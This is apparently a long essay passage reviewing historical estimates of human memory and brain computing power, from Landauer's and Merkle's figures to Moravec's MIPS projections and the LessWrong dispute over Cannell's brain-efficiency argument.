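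A person who memorised two bits per second for sixteen hours a day would collect about 3 × 10^9 bits in seventy years. Merkle gives somewhat over 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes, which fits on a compact disc. The calculation assumes that people memorise as steadily throughout their lives as they do in a laboratory, and that they never forget what they still remember after a few days.

Landauer also used measured rates of loss from very long-term memory, and made separate estimates from how much people need to know to do things that depend on memory. These estimates, too, came out around 10^9 bits. In one part of the work, he estimated how many words Stanford students knew and allowed 30 to 50 bits for each. Words cannot account for much of the total, since even 100,000 of them at 50 bits each is only 5 million bits.

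Later work on language fits with this. Francis Mollica and a colleague estimated how much a speaker has to store about sounds, word forms, meanings, word frequencies and grammar. Medical Xpress' *Researchers estimate it takes approximately 1.5 megabytes of data to store language* (2019) gives the total as about 1.56 megabytes, or 12.5 million bits, with only 700 bits for the rules of syntax. The total is about an eightieth of Landauer's figure for everything a person remembers.

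### A hundred neurons for every bit

Merkle saw a downward trend in these numbers, from von Neumann's very high estimate through the synapse counts to Landauer's modest and better supported one. The trend isn't very convincing, because the three estimates measure different things and a later estimate based on synapses was higher. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports that researchers at the Salk Institute put the brain's memory capacity at around a quadrillion bytes, ten times more than previously thought.

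| What the estimate measures | Bits | Compared with 10^9 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Nerve impulses in a lifetime (von Neumann) | 10^20 | 100 billion times |
| Synapse capacity (Salk Institute) | 8 × 10^15 | 8 million times |
| Synapses, at about one bit each | 10^13 to 10^15 | 10,000 to 1 million times |
| What people remember (Thomas Landauer) | 10^9 | 1 |
| Knowledge of one language (Mollica) | 1.25 × 10^7 | 1/80 |

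If Landauer's figure is right, the brain has about a hundred neurons, and between 10,000 and a million synapses, for every bit that a person can be shown to remember. This may be because the brain stores the same thing many times over, as Merkle suspected. Or many synapses may be used for seeing, moving and keeping the body running, and never store anything a memory test would measure. The tests may also miss a great deal. Merkle mentions that they did not cover skills such as riding a bicycle, or working memory, which holds things in mind for a few seconds.

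Landauer also suggested that people can retrieve facts so flexibly and creatively *because* they have far more hardware than the facts themselves require. Databases give some idea of how this could work. A list of a million customers takes up little space, but finding people instantly by name, street or past purchases requires an index for each kind of search, and together the indexes can take up more space than the list itself.

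Landauer's speculation is a problem for the conclusion Merkle drew. Merkle wrote that the small figure made human abilities look more approachable, and that a device with those abilities might need little more hardware than people already had in 1988, if only they knew how to organise it. If Landauer is right, organising a billion bits of memory well might take a million times as much space, which would put the machine out of reach again. If he is wrong, a clever programmer might manage it with a compact disc. The memory tests cannot show which is true, because they measure only what people can recall.

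Psychologists also argued over the figure. In 1988 the journal *Cognitive Science* published a critique, *Estimating Human Cognitive Capacities*, followed by a reply from Landauer, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities*. The title of the reply distinguishes how much a person remembers from how much they could remember. Merkle's article blurs this distinction when it calls the same number an estimate of "memory capacity".

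Transhumanists kept citing the number. A later post to the Extropy Institute's mailing list, *Re: "Who Do We Think We Are?"*, cited Landauer's 10^9 bits while disputing a claim that the brain's structure contains 10^27. The poster pointed out that, for the claim to be true, each of the brain's 10^14 connections would have to hold 10^13 bits. He added that Landauer's figure was for recall, and that recognition might be different. But many of Landauer's tests were recognition tests, so his figure already partly covers recognition.

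Landauer's figure, even if exactly right, is not much help to anyone hoping to scan a preserved brain. Nobody knows which synapses hold the billion bits, so a scanner would have to record every synapse. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing where 10^14 synapses lead would take almost 4 × 10^15 bits, not counting their strengths. A more efficient format could shrink this, since neurons mostly connect to others nearby, but probably not enough to fit on a compact disc. Someone writing an intelligent program from scratch could hope to work with Landauer's smaller figure.

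The gap is even wider in measurements of speed. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) reviews most of a century of experiments and concludes that human behaviour carries about 10 bits per second. Moravec's count of neuron states had given 40 × 10^12 bits per second for the brain. One of the paper's examples is Twenty Questions, in which twenty yes-or-no answers can single out one thing among about a million, so a player who thinks of something within a few seconds has made a choice worth 20 bits. The low rate does not imply that a computer handling 10 bits per second could replace a person, since working out whether a large number is prime can take billions of steps and the answer is a single bit.

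## Merkle's synapse, retina and energy calculations of 1989

Merkle had praised Thomas Landauer for measuring memory without guessing at the brain's hardware, but the following year he calculated the brain's speed from its hardware in three ways. He counted synapses, scaled up an estimate for the retina, and divided the brain's energy supply by the energy needed to move a nerve impulse one millimetre. He gave the first two a paragraph each and spent most of the article on the third.

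### Synapses and the retina

For the count, Merkle took 10^15 synapses and about 10 impulses per second, citing *Principles of Neural Science*, a textbook by Eric Kandel and James Schwartz:

10^15 synapses × 10 impulses per second = 10^16 synapse operations per second.

In 1989 Merkle used 10^15 synapses, the top of the range of 10^13 to 10^15 he had reported in 1988, and did not mention the lower estimates. With 10^13 synapses, the same firing rate gives 10^14 synapse operations per second.

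For the retina he considered the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. Most of them compare the light at the centre of a small patch of the image with the light around it. Merkle assumed that one comparison takes about 100 additions and that each cell makes 100 comparisons per second, citing a private communication from Tom Binford, a computer-vision researcher at Stanford. For the million fibres of the optic nerve, that makes

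100 additions × 100 times per second × 1,000,000 fibres = 10^10 additions per second.

Moravec got 10^9 because he assumed that the retina updates only ten times per second. A fair rate for human sight probably lies between 10 and 100 updates per second, since a film shown at ten frames per second looks jerky and a light that flickers 100 times per second looks steady.

Merkle then scaled up from the retina to the brain by the number of nerve cells. The retina has about 10^8, and the brain has between 10^10 and 10^12 according to the textbook he used, or 100 to 10,000 times as many. This gave 10^12 to 10^14 operations per second for the brain, which he noted agreed well with Moravec's estimate of 10^13.

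Moravec's and Merkle's retina-based estimates agree partly by luck. Moravec put the retina at 10^9 operations per second and multiplied by 10,000, while Merkle started with a rate ten times higher and multiplied by a range of factors centred on 1,000, so the differences cancel. The two estimates were also not independent.

### The cost of one millimetre

Many axons have a sheath of fatty insulation called myelin. The sheath has gaps about a millimetre apart, called nodes of Ranvier, where the membrane is bare. An impulse jumps from one node to the next, and Merkle counted each jump as one Ranvier operation.

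To find the energy of a jump, Merkle treated the membrane as a capacitor, a thin insulating layer with electric charge on either side. A passing impulse discharges the membrane, and the cell must then recharge it.

A node is about 2 microns long (a micron is a thousandth of a millimetre), and Merkle put its membrane area at 30 square microns. Nerve membrane has a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, so the node's capacitance is 3 × 10^-13 farads. The insulated stretch is 1,000 microns long, 500 times the length of the node, but myelin makes its capacitance per square micron 250 times smaller. Its capacitance is therefore twice the node's, and the total for both is 9 × 10^-13 farads.

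At rest, the inside of an axon is about 60 millivolts below the outside. Sodium ions are also more concentrated outside, which drives them inward as strongly as another 50 millivolts would. Merkle therefore used 110 millivolts:

energy per jump = ½CV² = ½ × 9 × 10^-13 × 0.11² ≈ 5 × 10^-15 joules.

The whole brain uses about 25 watts. Merkle rounded this down to 10 because much of the energy does no useful computing, and divided:

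10 watts / (5 × 10^-15 joules) = 2 × 10^15 Ranvier operations per second.

Merkle meant this figure as an upper limit and deliberately favoured high estimates. He chose a small node, and he pointed out that thicker fibres and fibres without myelin use more energy. He thought the limit was unlikely to be wrong by more than a factor of ten.

That margin seems a little too small. An axon without myelin that is 0.3 microns across, a plausible size for the thin fibres in the brain's grey matter, has about 940 square microns of bare membrane per millimetre. With Merkle's values for capacitance and voltage, an impulse along it would use almost 6 × 10^-14 joules per millimetre, eleven times his figure. If all the brain's fibres were like this, 10 watts would power less than 2 × 10^14 millimetres of impulse travel per second.

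In *Energetics of the brain and AI*, Sandberg puts the energy use of axons without myelin at 5 nanojoules per centimetre, 100,000 times Merkle's figure. By the same formula, a fibre would have to be more than 2 millimetres thick to use that much energy, so Sandberg's figure cannot be right for ordinary axons in the brain.

### One synapse per millimetre

Merkle wanted his answer in synapse operations, so he had to know how far an impulse travels between synapses. Neuroscience textbooks did not normally give this distance, so he inferred it from how fast people see. A person can recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds. Each synapse delays a signal by about one millisecond, so the signal can cross at most 100 synapses in that time. It probably travels about 100 millimetres, from the eye to the back of the brain and a little further. That is one synapse per millimetre, so he concluded that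 one Ranvier operation is about one synapse operation.

This inference is rough even on its own terms, because the signal has no time left to travel if synapses use up all 100 milliseconds. In the essay *Brain Efficiency*, on the discussion site LessWrong, Cannell (2022) allows about 10 milliseconds for each step, since a neuron has to collect a few incoming spikes before it passes a signal on. That gives ten steps in 100 milliseconds and a synapse every 10 millimetres, which would cut Merkle's limit to 2 × 10^14 synapse operations per second.

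The inference is also based on the wrong distance, the one a signal travels along a single chain of cells. An axon branches, and each spike reaches thousands of synapses besides the one on that chain. The conversion requires the number of synapses on a typical millimetre of fibre, counting every branch.

By Merkle's own figures, the brain can't average one millimetre of fibre per synapse. With 10^15 synapses, it would need 10^15 millimetres of fibre, or a billion kilometres. His node of Ranvier has a circumference of 15 microns, which makes the fibre nearly 5 microns thick, and a billion kilometres of it would fill about 18 cubic metres, far more than the volume of a brain.

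Cannell's figures for the energy used by the brain's wiring imply a total length of about a million kilometres, including dendrites. He counts 2 × 10^14 synapses, or about 200 per millimetre. At that density, nerve impulses travelling a total of 2 × 10^15 millimetres per second would produce 4 × 10^17 synapse operations per second, and the energy-based limit on the brain's computing power would be too high to be of much use.

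Merkle left out the energy that synapses use. Sandberg recalls a seminar at which Karlheinz Meier, a physicist who built brain-like computer hardware, estimated that one synaptic transmission uses about 10^-14 joules. At that rate, ten watts could power at most 10^15 transmissions per second, even if the wiring used no energy, which is within a factor of two of Merkle's limit. Merkle had also assumed far too few synapses per millimetre of fibre, and the two errors roughly cancelled.

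### From 10^13 to 10^16, and a trillion people on a desk

Merkle concluded that the brain has a raw computing power between 10^13 and 10^16 operations per second.

| Method | Merkle's result | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Counting synapses | 10^16 | Synapse operations per second |
| Energy | At most 2 × 10^15 | Ranvier operations per second |
| Retina scaling | 10^12 to 10^14 | Analog additions per second |

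The top of Merkle's range is his synapse-based estimate of 10^16, and the bottom is the middle of his retina-based range. He did not explain why he dropped the lower part of the retina range. He described the energy limit of 2 × 10^15 as only slightly smaller than the synapse-based estimate, though it is five times smaller. Taken strictly, the limit rules out 10^16, but that estimate remains possible if the limit could be wrong by a factor of ten.

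He then compared the brain with a desktop computer built by mature nanotechnology, which he expected to perform 10^25 gate operations per second or more. A gate is the simplest part of a computer that does any logic, with one or two bits going in and usually one coming out. He wrote that such a machine, with the right software, would have the abilities of a billion to a trillion human beings. These numbers come from dividing by the two ends of his range:

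10^25 / 10^16 = 10^9, a billion people

10^25 / 10^13 = 10^12, a trillion people.

In his division, Merkle equates a gate operation with a synapse operation in the first line and with an analog addition in the second. A computer needs about 40 gates to add two eight-bit numbers. If each of the retina's additions is equivalent to an eight-bit addition, the figure of a trillion people falls to 25 billion. A synapse operation might be equivalent to many more than 40 gate operations, or to fewer, depending on what the synapse contributes. Merkle had remarked that his units were not equally powerful, but he did not adjust for this here.

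### Donaldson's objections

Thomas Donaldson asked on the cryonics list what such a number means and gave reasons to think it didn't mean much. In his reply, Merkle restated each reason. Donaldson pointed out that a fast machine also needs software, and that somebody has to know how to connect its gates so that the machine can do what the brain does. Merkle agreed with both points and expected people to solve both problems.

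He also proposed a fallback in case nobody worked out how intelligence arises. Once engineers could image a brain with molecular precision, they could find out what each small region does, as physiologists had largely done for the retina. They could then build a substitute for each region and connect the substitutes in the brain's "grand pattern" without understanding that pattern. But he thought researchers would more likely combine what they learned from brains with what they learned by trying to write intelligent programs.

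In November 1989, Merkle wrote in *Large Scale Analysis of Neural Structures*, a report for Xerox, that a complete analysis of the connections between the cells of a human brain was only a few decades away, but nobody has completed one in the nearly four decades since.

Donaldson also argued that a computer's speed on one benchmark is a poor guide to its speed on another, because a computer designed for one problem will solve it faster than an equally complex computer designed for a different one. Merkle called this "true, but largely beside the point". The brain already performs certain tasks, so it sets a lower bound on what a device designed for those tasks can achieve. A machine designed for the same tasks with a million times the raw capacity would do them a million times faster, or do a million of them at once. Merkle expected both gains together, because future computers would have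 parts a million times faster than the brain's and a million times as many of them. The combined gain is a factor of a trillion, which matches the upper figure for his desktop machine.

This is a good answer for a machine that copies the brain's design, and Merkle assumed that its builders could look at the brain and take its good ideas. But such a machine doesn't need a total for the brain in operations per second, and neither did Drexler's million-fold speed-up. The total matters when judging whether an ordinary computer is fast enough. That requires converting synapse operations into instructions, and Donaldson's objection applies to the conversion.

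Merkle was more concerned that a thinking machine would do what its builders designed it to do than that it would turn against its masters, a fear that did not impress him. He asked who would set its tasks, since it might be someone we dislike. People could only think about this in advance if they knew such machines were possible, and he gave this as his reason for writing the article.

Donaldson and Merkle continued their argument in the January 1990 issue of Cryonics, the magazine of the cryonics organisation Alcor. It printed a piece by Donaldson on the real computational problems of cryonics, with a reply from Merkle.

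### Later figures for synapses, firing rates and energy

Donaldson guessed that a close look might put Merkle's estimate in doubt by a factor of ten. Later figures differ from Merkle's synapse count by a factor of ten to a hundred, and most of them also imply that the average neuron fires much less often than Merkle thought.

| Whose figures | Synapses | Signals per synapse per second | Synapse operations per second |
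|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle, 1989 | 10^15 | 10 | 10^16 |
| Meier, as reported by Sandberg | 10^15 | About 1 | 10^15 |
| Sandberg, upper limit from energy | 8 × 10^14 | 3.1 | 2.5 × 10^15 |
| Cannell | 2 × 10^14 | 0.5 | 10^14 |

The third row combines two of Sandberg's figures. He gives about 8,000 synapses for each of 100 billion neurons. He also reports that the brain's energy use limits neurons to an average of at most 3.1 spikes per second, and he considers even that limit optimistic. He says the brain does not have enough energy for more than 1% of its neurons to fire at the same time.

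Older work may have reported higher firing rates partly because an electrode in the cortex detects a cell only when it fires, so physiologists tended to study the more active cells. An energy budget also includes the silent cells.

On this energy budget, Merkle also allowed too much power for signalling. Sandberg attributes 28% of the brain's energy use to maintaining the resting voltage of neurons, another 10% to maintaining that of glial cells, and about 13% to spikes. Thirteen per cent of Merkle's 25 watts is about 3 watts, a third of what he allowed. At his figure for energy per millimetre, that would be enough for about 6.5 × 10^14 Ranvier operations per second.

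Transmitter release, transmitter recycling and calcium movement account for only about 1%. Meier estimates that synaptic transmission uses 10 of the brain's 20 watts, which is hard to reconcile with 1% even if his number also covers the ions that flow into the receiving cell. The energy used by a synapse operation is therefore less certain than a single figure of 10^-14 joules suggests.

Meier estimated that a spike uses 10^-10 joules across the whole neuron. At Merkle's 5 × 10^-15 joules per millimetre, an impulse would have to travel 20 metres to use that much. Either real fibres use far more energy per millimetre than Merkle estimated, or most of the energy goes to processes he left out. Merkle had warned his readers of both possibilities.

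Still, the energy method gave a better estimate of the firing rate than the textbook did. Its 2 × 10^15 operations per second, divided among 10^15 synapses, come to two signals per synapse per second, compared with the textbook's ten. Later researchers took energy budgets as evidence that the average neuron fires less often than the textbooks said, but Merkle treated the two results as roughly the same.

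Most of the hundredfold spread in Merkle's retina estimate came from not knowing how many neurons the brain has. Cannell gives about 80 billion, 800 times the retina's 10^8 cells, which narrows the estimate to 8 × 10^12 additions per second. That is slightly below the bottom of Merkle's final range.

### Cannell's use of the nerve impulse

Merkle's 5 × 10^-15 joules came up again in an argument about how much better than a brain a computer could be. Under Rolf Landauer's principle, a computer at body temperature must give off at least about 3 × 10^-21 joules of heat for each bit it erases. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had claimed that the brain is about a million times less efficient than physics allows. Cannell thought it was within about a factor of ten of the limit, at least for a machine of its size. If he was right, computers would have little room to improve once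 they matched the brain, and AI would be less likely to far surpass people quickly.

Merkle started with wires, which take up most of the space in both brains and chips. He treated a wire as a row of devices about a nanometre (a millionth of a millimetre) long, each of which uses at least the minimum energy needed to pass a bit to the next. A reliable signal needs more than this minimum, and he estimated that moving a bit one millimetre takes about 10^-13 joules, or 10^-14 with weak signals and elaborate error correction. For the whole brain, this comes to about 1 watt.

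Cannell cited Peter Lennie's *The cost of cortical computation* (2003) and Merkle for the actual energy use of the brain's wiring. He divided Merkle's figure for energy per millimetre by a million to get 5 × 10^-21 joules per nanometre, which he estimated was only about twice Landauer's minimum. He also repeated Merkle's rule of one synapse operation per millimetre, although his own figures imply about 200.

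The result depends on the division by a million. Without it, one Ranvier operation uses about 1.7 million times Landauer's minimum energy, close to the factor that Yudkowsky had claimed. The division is justified only if a nerve fibre passes on a bit a million times in each millimetre rather than once. In a myelinated fibre, the membrane boosts the impulse at the nodes, about once per millimetre, and nothing in Merkle's account of the fibre happens once per nanometre.

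Merkle's figure is also half the lowest energy Cannell gives for moving a bit one millimetre, which would make a nerve fibre more efficient than the supposed limit. Merkle set his figure low on purpose, so this may not refute Cannell's limit, but it makes the figure odd evidence for it.

### The critics and the prize

DaemonicSigil, a LessWrong contributor, replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023) that moving a bit requires no minimum amount of energy. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy. He also argued that a machine can use plenty of energy to store a bit reliably and recover most of that energy later. Only Landauer's minimum has to become heat, and only when the machine erases the bit. Cannell answered that he had meant conventional computers, which do not recover the energy, and accepted that he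 should say so more consistently.

In *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (2023), Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who was impressed by Cannell's analysis but could not judge it himself, offered money for a serious check. In response, a contributor called spxtr calculated the energy lost in 100 metres of rigid coaxial cable. With 1 watt of signal going in, the cable can carry about 160 billion bits per second and loses about 0.9 watts as heat. This loss is roughly 6 × 10^-17 joules per bit per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's lowest figure. A limit that followed from thermodynamics would apply to the cable too, even though it is too thick to use inside a chip, and spxtr concluded that the higher losses in chips come from engineering constraints.

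Steven Byrnes argued that the row of tiny devices was a poor model of a wire. If an engineer raises the voltage at one end of a wire a tenth of a millimetre long, even over a ten-billionth of a second, the voltage rises along the whole wire almost at once. The parts of the wire never hold different bits, so no part has to overwrite its old bit with its neighbour's, and Landauer's principle does not apply.

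In a separate argument, Cannell estimated that a synapse does about as much as a circuit that multiplies two numbers with eight-bit precision. Doing this with small, noisy electrical signals takes about 100,000 charged particles, which he found close to the number of ions that cross the membrane in David Attwell and Simon Laughlin's 2001 energy budget. All the brain's synapses together would then need at least 0.1 to 1 watt. DaemonicSigil replied that physics does not require multiplication to be done this way. By his calculation, a digital multiplication of the same precision could in principle use about 20,000 times less energy than Cannell's.

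A commenter in the prize thread who found the conclusion incredible had a simpler objection. To pass on one spike, a synapse releases some 10,000 transmitter molecules and thousands of ions cross the membrane, and the cells must then pump them all back. Cannell replied that the synapse also stores the strength of the connection and adjusts it as the brain learns, and that an electronic circuit would need 10,000 to 100,000 transistors or more to do the same work. If each transistor counts as a gate operation, Merkle's desktop machine would equal 10,000 to 100,000 people, rather than the billion he gave as his lower estimate.

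Another commenter doubted that the brain performs these multiplications in any useful sense. Simulating the particles in a container of gas might take 10^15 arithmetic operations per second, but nobody would say that the gas is doing that arithmetic. A computer with that rating can do whatever arithmetic its owner wants, whereas the gas, like the synapses, can only do what it does. Donaldson had made a similar point about benchmarks 34 years earlier.

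Sandberg had already shown that the brain's distance from the physical limit on energy efficiency depends heavily on what counts as computation. If each spike represents one binary decision, as one simple model of a neuron suggests, the brain erases about 10^11 bits per second and is about 11 orders of magnitude from the limit. If each synapse does the arithmetic needed to simulate a small patch of membrane in detail, the brain is within a factor of about 17 of the limit. His value for Landauer's minimum is about half the correct one, but that barely affects the comparison.

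David Wolpert, a physicist who studies how much energy computing requires, said in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020) that he expected estimates of the brain's computing based on Landauer's principle to be much too high, because a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along an axon. He thought some biological processes were highly efficient, such as the building of proteins in ribosomes.

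In July 2023, in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Gietelink Oldenziel awarded $150 each to DaemonicSigil, spxtr, Byrnes and Ege Erdil, who had suggested testing the limit on a real cable. He had once given a talk on Cannell's view, but now thought the model of wires as rows of tiny devices was "likely invalid". He described himself as a layman, so his opinion is weaker evidence than the cable calculation, which anyone can check.

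Byrnes wrote in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023) that he did not think the disagreement mattered directly for the risks of AI. One reason, given in a comment in the prize thread, is that even if a machine with human abilities used a thousand times as much power as a brain, its electricity would cost less per hour than the commenter's local minimum wage.

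Merkle's limit for the brain does not depend on who was right, because he divided by the energy he thought nerve fibres do use rather than the least they could use. The dispute does affect whether his desktop machine is feasible. If each of its 10^25 gate operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, it would give off almost 30 kilowatts, about as much as twenty electric heaters. To sit on a desk, it would have to avoid erasing bits in nearly all its operations. Cannell had left computers of that kind out of his analysis because he doubted they could be practical.

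## Moravec's 100 trillion instructions per second, 1997 to 1999

In the 1990s Moravec again based his estimate on the retina, as he had in *Mind Children*, but changed how he scaled it up to a whole brain. The result was 100 million MIPS, or 10^14 instructions per second, ten times his 1988 figure. He submitted it for publication in December 1997, in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, and used it again in his next book, *Robot* (1999).

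In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson complained that the paper read like a chapter of a popular book and did not try to anticipate objections. Moravec agreed that it was a popular chapter, and said he was better at making up ideas than at fighting for them. Several other readers also commented, and Moravec's replies contain some of the reasoning that the paper leaves out.

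### Scaling by volume

Moravec again rated the retina at 1,000 MIPS, enough for ten million edge and motion detections per second at about 100 instructions each. He put the brain at 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times the size of the retina:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

In 1988 Moravec had scaled by the number of neurons and used a factor of 10,000, so the switch to scaling by volume accounts for the whole tenfold rise.

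Sandberg objected in the commentary that the two tissues differ too much in structure to compare by volume, and he recommended counting neurons instead. He assumed the brain has 10^11 to 10^12 neurons, which is 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina. He concluded that Moravec's total might be one or two orders of magnitude too small, but his ratios are smaller than Moravec's and would make that total ten to a hundred times too large.

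Moravec replied that evolution can select two small neurons as easily as one twice the size, because both options require the same materials and energy. He therefore expected brains to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per cell. He suggested that one neuron with ten thousand synapses might match fifty neurons with fifty synapses each.

This is a sensible reason to distrust neuron counts, but volume is also a flawed measure. Much of the brain consists of long insulated fibres that carry signals between regions, and scaling by volume counts a cubic centimetre of these fibres as doing as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina.

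The factor of 100,000 also doesn't follow from the sizes Moravec gives. He describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. If it were a full centimetre square, its volume would be 0.05 cubic centimetres, and the brain would be 30,000 times as large. For the factor to be 100,000, the retina would have to measure about 5.5 millimetres on each side. *Brains, Eyes and Computers* (Moravec, 1998), a draft chapter for the book, gives the same sizes and factor.

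Moravec later counted only the layer that processes the image and left out the light-sensitive cells. The Foresight Institute's *Early retirement* quotes a version in which this layer weighs 0.02 grams and the brain is 75,000 times as heavy. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000) and *Robots, After All* (Moravec, 2003), the layer is two centimetres across and a tenth of a millimetre thick. At that size it would weigh about 0.03 grams, and the brain would be about 48,000 times as heavy.

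Even two centimetres seems too small for the retina. An eyeball is about 2.4 centimetres across, so its surface area is about 18 square centimetres, and the retina lines more than half of the inside. If the retina covers 10 square centimetres, its processing layer has a volume of 0.1 cubic centimetres.

| Size of the retina | Brain is larger by a factor of | Brain, at 1,000 MIPS per retina |
|---|---|---|
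| As Moravec's stated factor implies | 100,000 | 100 million MIPS |
| Processing layer, 0.02 grams | 75,000 | 75 million MIPS |
| Processing layer, 2 cm across | 48,000 | 48 million MIPS |
| Whole retina, 1 square centimetre | 30,000 | 30 million MIPS |
| Processing layer, 10 square centimetres | 15,000 | 15 million MIPS |

The papers of 2000 and 2003 also increase the number of instructions per detection from 100 to "a few hundred", but this change raises the total. At 300 instructions, the retina needs 3,000 MIPS, and a brain 75,000 times as heavy needs 225 million MIPS. Moravec kept rounding to 100 million MIPS. He called the step from retina to brain "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges". These discrepancies are tolerable for a figure meant to be right to within a factor of ten.

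### A thousand instructions per neuron

Moravec's estimate of 10^14 instructions per second allows 1,000 per second for each of the brain's 100 billion neurons. He thought this was probably not enough to simulate a real neuron, which can produce 1,000 finely timed pulses per second. His estimate was for very efficient programs that imitate the collective behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons. Each group gets a million instructions per second, about as much as the PDP-10 he had used as a student.

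The retina has about a hundred neurons for every fibre of the optic nerve, and Moravec's program replaces each hundred with one short calculation. To do the same for a thousand neurons elsewhere in the brain, a programmer would first have to know what those neurons do together.

The number is therefore of little use for uploading. The brain has about 100 trillion synapses by Moravec's count, so his computer could execute one instruction per synapse per second. At the firing rate Merkle had used, ten signals would arrive at each synapse each second.

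Scaling by volume also implies very different computing power per neuron in the retina and the brain. A thousand MIPS spread over the retina's 100 million neurons is 10 instructions per second for each neuron. The figure for a neuron in the brain is a hundred times higher because, by Moravec's figures, it takes up a hundred times as much space.

### Chess and memory

Moravec offered two checks on his total. The first was Deep Blue's match against Kasparov in 1997. Chess programs on ordinary computers executed about 16,000 instructions for each position they examined, and Deep Blue examined 200 million positions per second:

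16,000 × 200 million = 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or about 3 million MIPS.

Moravec put Deep Blue's computing power at about 1/30 of his estimate for the brain. Evolution did not shape brains for chess, so even Kasparov presumably uses his brainpower inefficiently when he plays. Moravec found an efficiency of 1/30 plausible, and since Kasparov and Deep Blue played about equally well, he took their match as support for his estimate.

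Nobody had measured that efficiency, however. Kasparov's efficiency would be about a third if the brain ran at 10 million MIPS, as Moravec had thought in 1988, and 1/300 if it ran at a billion. Neither figure is obviously absurd. The match does seem to rule out the 1 million MIPS implied by Sandberg's lower neuron count, because Kasparov would then have been using three times his brain's total power. But that assumes he and the machine chose moves by methods that needed equal amounts of computation, and he certainly did not examine 200 million positions per second, as the machine did.

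The second check compared speed with memory. Moravec observed that computers have tended to come with about one byte of memory for each instruction they can execute per second. The first electronic computers had a few thousand of each, medium-sized machines of 1980 had a million, and the largest supercomputers of the late 1990s had a trillion. At this ratio, a computer needs about a second to go through all its memory. Moravec argued that customers keep the ratio steady because they consider whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory. The original Macintosh of 1984 had half a MIPS and an eighth of a megabyte, so it seemed fast but could run only small programs. A later model with the same speed and four megabytes was intolerably slow.

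For the brain, Moravec assumed that each synapse stores one byte:

10^14 synapses × 1 byte = 10^14 bytes, or 100 million megabytes.

At 100 million MIPS, the brain has the same ratio of memory to speed as a computer. Sandberg thought one byte per synapse agreed with experience from modelling, but Moravec introduced the figure with "lets say", and Merkle had collected estimates of the synapse count that ran from 10^13 to 10^15. Defining memory as what a person remembers gives a much lower result. Thomas Landauer put this at 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, which by the same rule would call for a computer of 125 MIPS, about as fast as a good personal computer of 1997.

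The rule is also loose for computers. Moravec listed machines that depart from it, such as audio processors, which have many MIPS per megabyte, and automatic data libraries, which have many megabytes per MIPS. He suspected that flying insects do too. If both brain figures were roughly right, one would expect them to match within about a factor of ten, but the match could easily be a coincidence.

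### Thirty years at 1 MIPS

Many AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away, because fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec answered that for thirty of those years AI programs had run on computers of about 1 MIPS, while computers in general became a hundred thousand times more powerful.

After 1990 the computing power available to a single program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. Moravec matched what programs could do to the speed of the computers they ran on. At 1 MIPS a robot could track a white line, at 10 MIPS it could follow a complex grey patch, and at 100 MIPS it could follow a road. In 1996 a program called EQP ran for five weeks on a 50 MIPS computer and proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. The same run would have taken almost five years on a 1 MIPS machine.

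All this supports the claim that faster computers bring better AI. It is much weaker evidence about the brain's computing power, because the history would look the same whether a computer could match the brain at 10^12 instructions per second or needed 10^16.

Moravec expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once their hardware cost about $1,000, and he predicted 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. A personal computer of 1997 had over 100 MIPS, so home computers had to become almost a million times faster, which takes about 20 doublings. At one doubling a year, the rate he reported for the late 1990s, they would reach 100 million MIPS by 2017. His date fits a doubling time of 18 months better.

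### Hanson's questions

Hanson asked whether progress in AI depends on the typical researcher's computer or on the fastest one that any researcher can use. If it depends on the typical computer, he argued, funders could speed up progress by giving supercomputers to a few people and firing everyone else. If it depends on the fastest, Moravec had to show that nobody in AI had more than 1 MIPS before 1990, but Hanson thought that some researchers had used Connection Machines, which contained thousands of small processors.

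Moravec had tried one himself in 1992, during a sabbatical at the company that made them. He adapted his robot mapping program to a machine with 4,096 processors in half a dozen ways, but data moved between the processors so slowly that he never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. As for firing people, he calculated that giving all the equipment to 1% of the sites would make each of them a hundred times more powerful, a lead of about seven years, but that the political fallout would probably cut funding by 90%. Hanson pointed out that the remaining sites would still have a tenfold gain, equivalent to a lead of over three years.

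Moravec then conceded that other bottlenecks would appear in extreme cases, but still held that under current conditions "computer power is the pacing factor for AI". A few days later he sent a small model that starts with 1,000 researchers. Each researcher costs $100,000 a year and has a 100 MIPS computer that costs the same. In the model, full human performance needs 100 million MIPS, and the price of computing halves every year.

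| Researchers | Computing power for each, compared with the baseline | Year when each has about 100 million MIPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 |

Moravec redistributed only the computing budget. Adding the salaries of the people who lost their jobs would buy almost as much computing again and bring the smallest group's date forward by another year. He still did not think ten people could succeed by year 14, because he expected AI to come from a great deal of trial and error. Some of that depends on luck, he wrote, and "luck depends on having enough lottery tickets".

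Hanson replied that the model needed to include how many trials AI would take, and how the number of successful trials depends on researchers and computing power. If adding researchers never made each one less effective, the best plan would be to stop all research now and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Neither man had numbers for this, but Moravec came closest with a guess that evolution had produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 experiments in survival, including failures.

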